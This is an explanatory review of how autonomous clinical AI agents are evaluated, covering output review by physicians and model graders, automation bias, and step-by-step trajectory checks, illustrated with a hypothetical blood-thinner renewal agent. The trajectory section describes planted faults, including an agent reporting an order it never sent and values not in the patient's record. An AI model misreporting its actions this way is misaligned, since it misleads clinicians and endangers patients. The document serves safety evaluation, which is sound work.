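# Evaluating autonomous AI agents in clinical care: the limits of output review and simulation, other tests, and barriers to use

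## What an autonomous clinical agent is, and what showing it to be safe requires

An autonomous clinical agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes steps in a patient's care, such as renewing a prescription or ordering a blood test, without a clinician approving each one. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation and write commands for other software. Developers connect the model to tools such as the patient's electronic health record, a database of drug interactions and a link to the pharmacy. The model uses one tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it finishes the case or hands it to a human.

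Agents of this kind have started to reach patients. In January 2026 the US state of Utah announced a programme in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

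Developers mostly test such systems by having doctors or other language models grade the finished answers, and by running the agent on simulated patients played by a language model or a human actor. Both methods are fairly cheap and put no real patient in danger. It is much less clear whether they can show that an agent is safe to release, and the answer depends on what "agent" and "safe" mean.

### What separates an agent from other medical software

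Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four features: a loop in which intermediate results affect the next operation, calls to outside tools or databases, memory that persists between steps, or several modules with delegated roles. They excluded language models that only answer medical questions, because these have none of the four features.

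That test concerns how engineers built the system, not who approves what it does, which is one reason developers and clinicians disagree over the word "agentic". A program can plan, call tools and remember, and still pass everything it produces to a doctor. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the system is capable of. They grade it by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to approver near the top and observer at the highest. A system can also be autonomous without much agency. For example, some software screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, but it performs only that one fixed task.

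Published definitions do not always distinguish working without human input from acting without human approval. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026) describes autonomous clinical agents as systems that can complete a diagnostic workflow "without continuous human input". An agent that works alone for ten minutes and then queues an order for a doctor's signature would meet that description, although the doctor still decides. For safety, whether a doctor must approve the order matters more than how long the agent works alone.

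*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) gives "What is MRI?" as a question for a tool that only informs. A decision-support tool answers whether an MRI is appropriate for a particular patient, but takes no action. A drafting tool gathers the earlier results, writes the order and queues it for sign-off. The paper's scale stops at drafting, whereas an autonomous agent would go on to place the order.

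That last step changes the possible consequences of a mistake. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of a transcription error, which in older software leaves a flawed note that somebody may read and correct. In an agent's workflow, the same error can trigger medication orders before any clinician steps in.

### A scale of autonomy

Xu, Li and colleagues propose a scale with four risk tiers, each defined by the harm an error could cause. In R0, errors disrupt administration or compromise privacy. In R1, they misinform patients. In R2, they influence a diagnosis or treatment decision, and in R3, they can cause immediate harm through a direct intervention or a time-critical action. A system belongs to the tier that matches the worst harm its errors could plausibly cause in its intended use.

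| Level | What the agent may do | Risk tiers | Suggested minimum controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: suggest only | Gives recommendations, summaries or explanations; takes no action in other systems | R0–R2 | A human stays responsible for decisions; the system communicates key uncertainties and links claims to evidence; filters catch harmful output; logs allow review |
| A1: draft for sign-off | Writes drafts; nothing enters a record until a human approves it | R0–R2 | Explicit approval; saved versions and edits; a clear line between draft and approved text; a checklist for high-impact drafts |
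| A2: execute with gates | Calls tools and performs bounded actions, subject to policy checks and explicit authorisation of sensitive steps | R1–R3 | Narrow access to tools; rule-based checks before each action; human authorisation of high-risk actions; monitoring with alerts, escalation and, where feasible, rollback |
| A3: autonomous execution | Completes tasks of many steps without step-by-step approval | R2–R3 | Predefined tasks and contexts only; real-time supervision with an immediate stop; complete action logs; regular safety evaluation and incident reporting |

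The assistant that OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health built for primary care is at A0. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a non-autonomous safety net that offers suggestions to physicians during live practice.

Their own agent, MIRA, behaves like an A3 system. It questions a patient by chat, orders and interprets tests, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and arranges admission, without a doctor approving the steps. But it works in an imitation electronic health record with no connection to real care, and the patient is another language model.

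Doctronic's system in Utah changes level on this scale, though its software could stay the same. Under the plan that Fortune (2026) described at the launch, a doctor reviews the first 250 prescription renewals in each category of drug, which is roughly A1. After that, the system processes renewals by itself and reviewers check a 10% sample afterwards. This is A3, because no prescription waits for the review.

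Xu, Li and colleagues found no A3 system in use, but they finished their search in October 2025, before Utah's announcement. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, July 2026) says that no current system fully reaches the top of its three-level scale. That level is much more demanding than A3, because it requires an agent to run a whole clinical workflow, from checking the quality of a scan through diagnosis to scheduling the follow-up. An agent can have full autonomy over a narrow job, such as renewing prescriptions, without meeting that requirement.

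### An example: renewing a blood thinner

Blood thinners, or anticoagulants, slow blood clotting. Doctors prescribe them to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain. The drugs prevent strokes but also cause bleeding, so an agent that handles them can do harm by renewing a prescription it should have stopped or by letting the supply lapse when the patient needed it. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* includes apixaban, one of the most widely used anticoagulants.

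Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes how an AI system renews prescriptions in Utah. The system verifies the patient's prescription history through a national prescription network and uses a commercial drug database to screen for interactions, allergies and contraindications. If it flags nothing, it sends the renewal directly to the pharmacy; otherwise it connects the patient to a physician. The agent in the example has a slightly wider role, because it also interviews the patient and reads laboratory results from the health record. It then renews the prescription, refuses, or escalates, meaning it hands the case to a human clinician. On the scale above it is an A3 agent, and arguably in tier R3, since a wrong renewal leads directly to a patient taking the drug.

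Most renewals are uneventful, but changes in a patient's health or circumstances since the last one can make a renewal unsafe. The chair of Utah's medical board told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous when a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding, and that after six months he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed. Patients may never mention some of these changes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists data from patient records that are relevant to renewals in general, including kidney and liver tests, trends in blood pressure and heart rate, and new diagnoses such as chronic kidney disease.

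An 81-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation might ask the agent for another three months of full-dose apixaban. The agent should escalate this request. Since her last prescription, her creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has risen from 1.1 to 1.6 milligrams per decilitre. The US label halves the dose for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet two of three criteria: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a creatinine of at least 1.5. She now meets the age and creatinine criteria. She has also started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. It adds to her risk of bleeding, but she does not think of it as a medicine worth reporting.

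### What it means to call the agent safe

Calling an agent "safe" here is a claim about how often it leads to harm and how severe that harm is, in a named population and setting, compared with the care those patients would otherwise get. The claim is hard to test if any of these parts is missing.

A safety claim has to cover both the rate and the severity of harms, because an agent can reduce one harm while increasing another. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 patients have 200 major bleeds and 150 strokes in a year under usual care, but 230 bleeds and 100 strokes with the agent. The total falls from 350 to 330. Weighted harm falls from 500 to 430 if a stroke counts as twice as bad as a bleed, but rises from 550 to 560 if a bleed counts as twice as bad as a stroke. Because the result depends on this weighting, whoever makes the claim has to state it in advance.

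The population and setting matter because an agent may do well with sixty-year-olds whose blood tests are all in one record system, and badly with patients in their eighties whose results are in hospital records it cannot access. A claim that an agent is "safe for renewing apixaban" therefore needs to specify the patients and setting it covers.

Showing that an agent is safe also requires comparing it with usual care, which includes unanswered phone calls, lapsed prescriptions and renewals that a tired doctor approves at a glance. This baseline can be low. High blood pressure can be treated with cheap and effective drugs, yet only one in four US patients with the condition has it under control, according to PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026). An agent that makes some mistakes could still leave such patients better off. But an agent could also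 do worse than usual care, for instance where a specialist clinic already follows everyone on a blood thinner closely. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), test scores on a fixed set of questions can establish that a model's outputs are plausible, but not whether care gets better or worse once clinicians and patients act on them.

### From test results to release: six premises

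Suppose the developer of the blood-thinner agent runs it on 2,000 simulated requests, and a panel of doctors marks 98% of its decisions as correct. The developer wants to conclude that releasing the agent to patients would be safe in the sense just defined. That conclusion requires six premises, because it does not follow from the score alone.

1. The graded answers were right. When the panel marked a renewal as correct, renewing really was the proper decision for that patient. This is a claim about the reference standard, meaning whatever the graders take as the right answer, and about how well they applied it.

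2. The agent reached its answers by acceptable steps. It checked the creatinine result and asked about bleeding and other medicines before it renewed. It did not arrive at the right decision by approving nearly everything in a test where nearly everything deserved approval.

3. The test patients behaved like real ones. They forgot things, misunderstood questions and left out the ibuprofen about as often, and in much the same ways, as people who actually take apixaban.

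4. There were enough cases to reveal rare serious harm. If the agent would cause a fatal bleed once in several thousand renewals, the test was large enough that an error of that kind would probably have turned up in it.

5. Patients fare no worse with the agent than without it. Counting bleeds, strokes and the effects of missed doses, those who use the agent do at least as well as similar patients who renew in the ordinary way.

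6. The agent and its setting stay as tested, or someone catches the departures. The model, the drug list, the supply of laboratory results and the mix of patients remain what they were during testing. Where one of them changes, somebody notices in time to act.

### Where the published evidence comes from

So far, very little evidence on clinical agents comes from patient care. Xu, Ko and Kvedar's evidence map sorts 29 systems by the strength of the studies behind them. Tier E0 means no peer-reviewed evaluation, and E1 covers early observation or simulation. E2 requires a prospective comparison in a working clinic without randomisation, and E3 requires a randomised or similarly strong trial that shows an effect on outcomes that matter to patients. Twenty of the systems are at E0, nine are at E1, and none has reached E2 or E3.

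Even the E1 label is generous for some entries, such as Oracle's clinical agent and Salesforce's Agentforce, which rest on observational claims in vendor or press material. The map also covers software for billing, scheduling and drug discovery, and it includes only systems that work under human oversight, so it provides little direct evidence about agents that treat patients alone. Its tiers are intended as measures of "developmental readiness, not deployment readiness".

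Reviews with other inclusion rules had similar findings. Xu, Li and colleagues collected 223 studies and report that 103 relied mainly on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), 38 used simulation and 30 used past patient data. Six were pilots in clinics and six were prospective studies with real patients. These groups add up to 183, so at least 40 studies have no reported setting, but the imbalance is far too large for those to include many clinical trials. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of an agent and kept 43 studies, most of them in simulated or laboratory settings. These studies usually measured efficiency or diagnostic accuracy, and rarely safety.

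## What review of an agent's answers can and cannot show

In the blood-thinner example, the 98% score came from output review, in which a panel judged the agent by its finished decisions. The score supports a claim of safety only if the panel was right, which is the first of the six premises. Output review works well for showing what an agent knows and which of two versions is better. It is much weaker at finding errors that leave no trace in the text, and doctors also miss many errors that the text does show.

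### How output review works

Evaluators can rarely grade every case, so they begin by choosing which ones to grade. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The scribe helped to write 7,545 notes, and physicians graded 356 of them, or 4.7%. Evaluators can estimate the ordinary error rate from a random sample. If they weight the sample towards difficult cases, they find more failures but lose that estimate.

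Next, the evaluators write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain or avoid, or of errors to look for. The scribe pilot's rubric listed four types of error: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (invented content) and bias. Physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. A rubric for the blood-thinner agent might require it to check the latest creatinine result, ask about bleeding and refuse to renew a dose that no longer fits the label.

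Physicians or another language model can then apply the rubric. Evaluators often hide the origin of each answer so that graders cannot favour a human or a machine. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons answered patients' questions with and without AI drafts. Two of the other surgeons then rated each answer without knowing which method had produced it.

The grades also need a reference standard. For exam questions this is an answer key, but for a renewal decision it is usually the panel's own verdict. When panel members disagree, evaluators can take a majority vote or settle each disputed case separately (adjudication).

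### Measuring agreement between graders

Two doctors who mark most decisions as correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of cases on which the graders agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two doctors grade 100 of the agent's renewal decisions, with these invented results:

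| | Doctor B: correct | Doctor B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: correct | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Doctor A: wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two reviewers each judge the same 100 cases and mark 90 of them "correct". They agree on 88 cases, so the observed agreement (Po) is 0.88. By chance they would both say "correct" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "wrong" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.82. Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), which is 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33.

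That kappa is low for two doctors who agree 88% of the time. Ye and colleagues warn that this can happen when one verdict is much more common than the other. If each doctor had marked half of the decisions as wrong and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76. But the low figure also reflects a real problem, because both doctors objected to only four of the 16 decisions that at least one of them objected to. Since most renewals deserve approval, evaluators of a renewal agent should publish the whole table, not just kappa or the percentage agreement.

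### Model graders, and how evaluators check them

Physicians' time is expensive, so the largest tests have physicians write the rubric and a language model apply it. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. ClinConsensus is a Chinese successor to HealthBench, with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes a Japanese version.

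Evaluators check a model grader by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades for this purpose, each recording whether a model's reply met a criterion. Evaluators usually measure agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the grader gives that verdict to most of the replies that physicians gave it to, and to few others. Physicians marked 77% of the replies as met, so a grader that marked every reply as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

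GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 when OpenAI released the benchmark, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 replies. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested another grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another. However, on the 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* shares with HealthBench's file, its English-language graders scored only 0.667 to 0.674, against 0.728 among the physicians. Model graders thus come close to physicians on this kind of task, but physicians do not agree very well with one another.

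A grader that agrees with physicians on average can still be too lenient or too strict. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a specific conversation. The gap varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction could remove it, and scores from the two graders are not comparable. According to Ye and colleagues, model graders also tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model, and their judgements can change with the order in which two answers are presented. To address self-preference, *JHealthBench-L* reports a second grader's ranking whenever the grader and the graded model come from the same developer.

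### What the method establishes well

Output review is a good test of knowledge. If the blood-thinner agent did not know the label's criteria for halving the dose of apixaban, a few dozen well-chosen cases would probably show it. Output review also catches gross errors, such as a prescription for the wrong drug, which graders seldom disagree about.

Output review is most dependable for comparing two versions of an agent, because a grader's leniency affects both in much the same way. For example, on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer benchmark for clinicians' tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside the company's workspace for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. These scores don't measure how often the model would be right in a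 clinic, because about a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to make models fail, and OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations.

Some companies have run output review on a large scale. Hippocratic AI, which makes voice agents that telephone patients, has had thousands of clinicians rate its agents' calls. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses as safe and accurate, The Decoder reports. Reviews this large give a more precise estimate of how often answers are safe and accurate, but adding raters does not help catch an error if they all lack the information needed to recognize it.

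These tests also grade what a model writes, while developers increasingly sell systems that act. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agents that operate healthcare software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). The computer scientist Deborah Raji told Science News that the further a test is from a system's actual use, the harder it is to understand how the system fails (*Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*).

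### Reviewers disagree about the right answer

A reviewer can grade a decision as right only if there is a right answer, and physicians often disagree on what it is. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the benchmark's physician graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two graders and each had only to decide whether a reply met one criterion.

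A few careless or unusually harsh graders do not explain the disagreement rate. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% came from neither. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing graders would do little to reduce it.

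Giving reviewers fuller cases might help somewhat more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation had missing context or ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But the effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

One reply to this objection is that doctors mostly disagree about borderline answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found split verdicts in 38.5% of cases where the reply did badly with physicians, but in only 1.9% where nearly all of them passed it. Part of that difference is arithmetic, since there is little room for a split when nearly everyone agrees, but a weaker pattern remained after they corrected for this. A panel's verdict is therefore more reliable on an obviously wrong renewal than on a close call. But many of the dangerous cases for a blood thinner are close calls, such as an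 elderly patient whose kidney function is just short of the threshold for a lower dose.

Another remedy is to adjudicate disagreements between the AI and humans, which sometimes shows that the AI was right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the staff had made an error and the AI was correct.

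The instructions that graders receive can matter even more than who they are. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Software first listed possible errors, and AI reviewers then tried to refute each one. With the same model, evidence and settings, changing the review instruction raised the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. An error rate means little unless readers know how the graders were told to count. The same is true of rates of physician agreement with an agent, including those from Utah's prescription pilot.

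A precise rubric makes grades more consistent. The companion study *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) asked pairs of models to grade the importance of clinical details. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.18 without a written rubric and 0.66 with one, although the two comparisons used different pairs of models and different sets of details. Graders that agree can still all be wrong if none of them has the fact that matters.

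### The agent never asked

In another hypothetical case, a 72-year-old man takes the right dose of apixaban and has normal kidney tests. The agent checks his results, screens for drug interactions, asks whether he has started any new medicines and renews the prescription. It does not ask about black stools, a common sign of bleeding in the stomach or upper intestine. His stools have been black for a week, but he blames something he ate and does not mention it.

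A physician who reviews the case sees a polite conversation, normal results and the correct dose. Renewal is reasonable on that evidence, so the physician marks it as correct, and the case counts towards the agent's 98%. A second reviewer would probably agree, because both rely on what the agent chose to gather.

Model graders have trouble detecting that an answer omits a fact, even when they have access to that fact. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a sound note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact from the visit transcript, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered statement. They tested whether eight designs of model grader gave the flawed copy the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the prompt or taking several votes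 did not produce a usable detector.

Changing the grader's task helped more. When the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. When it did both steps in a single prompt, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound ones. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions. Neither could have helped the man on apixaban, because the transcript did not mention his black stools.

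A rubric can list the questions an agent must ask. If one criterion is "asks about black stools or other signs of bleeding", the reviewer can fail the agent without knowing the patient's answer. Reviewers can also compare the agent's reply with one that a doctor wrote independently. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that Dartmouth researchers did something similar with 146,000 real conversations between patients and primary care physicians. They measured how closely AI drafts matched what physicians would write, and found that the drafts often skipped follow-up questions.

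These are improvements, but somebody has to think of the question beforehand. Doctors also do not always agree on when an agent should ask for more information. Borgohain and Mariathas compared seven groups of HealthBench criteria, and the rate of disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, for those on seeking context.

The scoring rule can also hide the failure. HealthBench adds up points, so strengths in one area make up for gaps in another. On a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, an agent that did everything except ask about bleeding would get 90%. *ClinConsensus* uses a threshold, which is stricter, but an answer could still pass without asking about bleeding. For a drug like apixaban, it would be safer to fail any renewal that misses a compulsory criterion.

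Even then, a failed criterion shows only that the agent worked carelessly. Someone has to speak to the patient, examine him or follow what happens to him to learn whether the renewal was wrong. Other errors, such as never opening a laboratory result, are visible only in a log of the agent's steps. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that researchers assessed the reliability of the process less consistently than performance on the task.

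### Reviewers miss errors in plain view

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues measured it in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Around 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

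Three physicians, unaware of group assignments, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Participants averaged 84.9% when all the recommendations were sound and 73.3% when half the cases contained errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole effect came from the flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per flawed case. The trial was small, and real systems would not normally be wrong half the time. But the participating physicians knew that AI makes mistakes and could choose whether to use it.

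Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

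Both experiments tested doctors who were making a diagnosis, whereas a panel member's job is to find fault. The closest evidence on checking finished text comes from AI-drafted messages to patients. Sharma and colleagues had nine surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by revising a draft from GPT-4o. When they could edit the draft directly, the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). Some of the changes mattered. For example, one surgeon corrected a draft that told patients no needle goes into the eye during surgery. But the surgeons often left advice they disagreed with if it was "not completely wrong". One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair but didn't change the draft, which said one week.

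A low editing rate could mean either good drafts or poor checking, and planting errors in the drafts can show which. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that contained known errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions.

Suppose the panel in the blood-thinner example did as well as that and never marked a good decision as wrong. Since it marked 2% of decisions as errors, the agent would have been wrong in 6% of cases if the panel caught a third of the errors, and in 8% if it caught a quarter. On 2,000 requests, that is 120 to 160 wrong decisions instead of 40. These figures are illustrations, because a panel whose only task is grading might do much better than busy doctors answering messages, but they show how much the score depends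 on a catch rate that evaluators seldom report.

There is also evidence that human review works. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the drafts that clinicians chose to use had 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 overall. The surgeons who revised AI drafts also did better than those who wrote from scratch, with seven answers rated harmful compared with 14. Reviewers can miss many errors and still give patients better answers than a doctor alone would have. These results are a good argument for keeping the doctor, but an autonomous agent has no such reviewer and would have sent the message about the needle unchanged.

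*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that assisted consultations with specialists in a live care trial and found no sign of automation bias. The researchers could not reliably tell from the physicians' notes which of them had used the chatbot's help, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. However, those physicians met their patients and could ask their own questions, an independent source of information that a panel member reading a transcript does not have.

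Careful review also takes time. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, one doctor would need 150 hours to check 2,000 cases and would be tempted to skim. A proper panel also needs more than one doctor.

Evaluators can ask graders to decide each case before seeing the agent's decision, so that they have no suggestion to follow. They can also direct graders' attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the scores of three other models. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control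 group's, with a wide confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

Evaluators could plant known errors among the test cases, measure how many a panel catches, and adjust the agent's score to match. If a panel finds 30 of 50 planted errors, it probably also misses about 40% of the real ones. The adjustment covers only errors that a reader could find in the material, so the case of the man with black stools would still count as a success.

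## Checking the steps the agent took

A log of the agent's steps would show that it never asked this man about bleeding. Trajectory evaluation uses such logs to test the second premise, that the agent reached its answers by acceptable steps. Evaluators grade both the final decision and the trajectory, which is the full sequence of questions, record look-ups, tool calls and actions in one case.

### What a log contains

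*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) divides a trajectory into a task, a series of steps and a final answer. Each step contains the agent's written reasoning, its request to the record system, and the system's reply. Some requests read data, such as a laboratory result, and others submit something, such as a drug order. If the agent talks to patients, the log should also include the conversation.

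Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), writing about agents in drug development in *VITAL*, propose logging each decision the agent left to a human and each point where a safeguard or escalation rule applied. They compared existing standards and regulations and found that many mention audit trails but few define how to reconstruct what an agent did between receiving a task and finishing it.

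### The right dose from the wrong record

Suppose an 82-year-old woman who weighs 70 kilograms asks the agent to renew full-dose apixaban, 5 milligrams twice a day. She meets the label's age criterion for a lower dose but not the weight criterion, so the dose depends on her creatinine. Her latest result is 1.1, below the threshold of 1.5, so the full dose is right. But the agent reads the result of another patient at the clinic with the same name.

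| What the agent does | What comes back | Fixed check |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the patient by name | Two record numbers | None applies |
| Requests the latest creatinine under the wrong number | 1.0 | Fail: the number is not this patient's |
| Asks about bleeding and new medicines | "No" to both | Pass: it asked the required questions |
| Orders 5 milligrams twice a day for the right patient | Order accepted | Pass: permitted drug and dose |
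| Reports a creatinine of 1.0 and an unchanged dose | – | Fail: the value is not in this patient's record |

The decision is correct, and a panel that sees only the decision would mark it that way. If the woman's own creatinine had risen to 1.6, the same mistake would have given her twice the correct dose. Software can catch the error by comparing two record numbers.

Ghafouri planted errors of this kind to test whether language models acting as judges would notice them. The experiment used 416 copies of 193 correct trajectories, with one error in each copy. In 60 copies, a request used another patient's record number, and half of those still ended in the same answer as the original. Other copies had a dose ten times too high or too low, a missing laboratory check, or an order that the agent reported but never sent.

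Six models then judged the originals and the copies separately. Ghafouri subtracted the share of originals that a judge flagged from the share of faulty copies it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. These are the results for judges told to examine each step, on faults that left the final answer unchanged:

| What the judge saw | Discrimination score | Correct trajectories flagged |
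|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests | 0.46 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 7% |
| Also the agent's written reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

The result in the first row was almost inevitable because the judge saw the same text in both versions. The large gain came from the replies, which let a judge compare what the agent did with what the record contained.

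### Fixed rules and judgement

Many checks need no medical opinion. Ghafouri's rule-based checker verifies that the agent used the right patient's record, looked up the required laboratory result before ordering, and chose the correct dose. It also verifies that the values the agent reported appear in the system's replies, and that the agent sent the orders it claimed to have sent. A hospital could run similar rules during care to block an order before it reaches the pharmacy.

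Together, the checker and the model judges caught 97% of the planted faults. That figure probably overstates how well they detect faults, because Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the correct trajectories, and several of the planted faults are exactly what its rules test for. Mistakes that agents make on their own may not match the rules as closely.

Other steps call for judgement, such as whether to wait for another test or send a patient home. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases to AI systems in stages, showing them only the evidence available at each point. A model judge rated every decision for potential harm and, separately, for clinical validity. Clinicians rated a sample of the decisions, and the researchers used those ratings to correct the judge's rates.

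Among trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% of those from a Chinese teaching hospital included a decision that could cause moderate or severe harm, compared with 76.2% for cases from a US hospital and 39.6% for a public set of written cases. The mix of AI systems differed across the three sets, so these percentages don't show which cases were hardest. In most failures, the agent omitted an urgent action or reached a conclusion too early.

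A defensible treatment can carry moderate risk, so the 55.2% is not an error rate. But about one in four of the same correct diagnoses (24.8%) followed a clinically unacceptable decision.

Graders disagree about an agent's steps as well as its final answers. Chen and colleagues found that their model judge and the clinicians differed most on potential harm. In one example from *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), an automatic metric ranked three trajectories for a 95-year-old man with chest pain as high, medium and low in quality. Experts scored them 3.67, 2.67 and 3.33 out of 5 on average, preferring the "low" one to the "medium" one.

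### Partial completion and recovery

An agent can do most of a task and still fail it. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) tested eight agents on 342 tasks, including 100 from PhysicianBench, whose long tasks involve retrieving records, placing orders and writing documentation. On the PhysicianBench tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 for completing individual parts but only 0.38 for completing whole tasks.

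Even the 0.38 is generous. It is a "Pass@3" score, which estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds:

Pass@3 = 1 − (1 − p)³

If an agent succeeds in a third of its attempts at a task (p = 1/3), the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 0.70, but a patient gets only one attempt. The chance that all three succeed, p³, is 0.04.

Partial credit helps developers find where an agent fails but, like points on a rubric, it can hide a dangerous step. One of Tang and Wang's scores is a weighted sum of the share of required evidence that the agent retrieved and whether it tied that evidence to the right patient. With equal weights, an agent that found all the evidence but tied it to the wrong patient would get half marks. Their score for conduct is stricter and falls to zero after any critical violation, which for a renewal agent should include reading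 the wrong patient's record.

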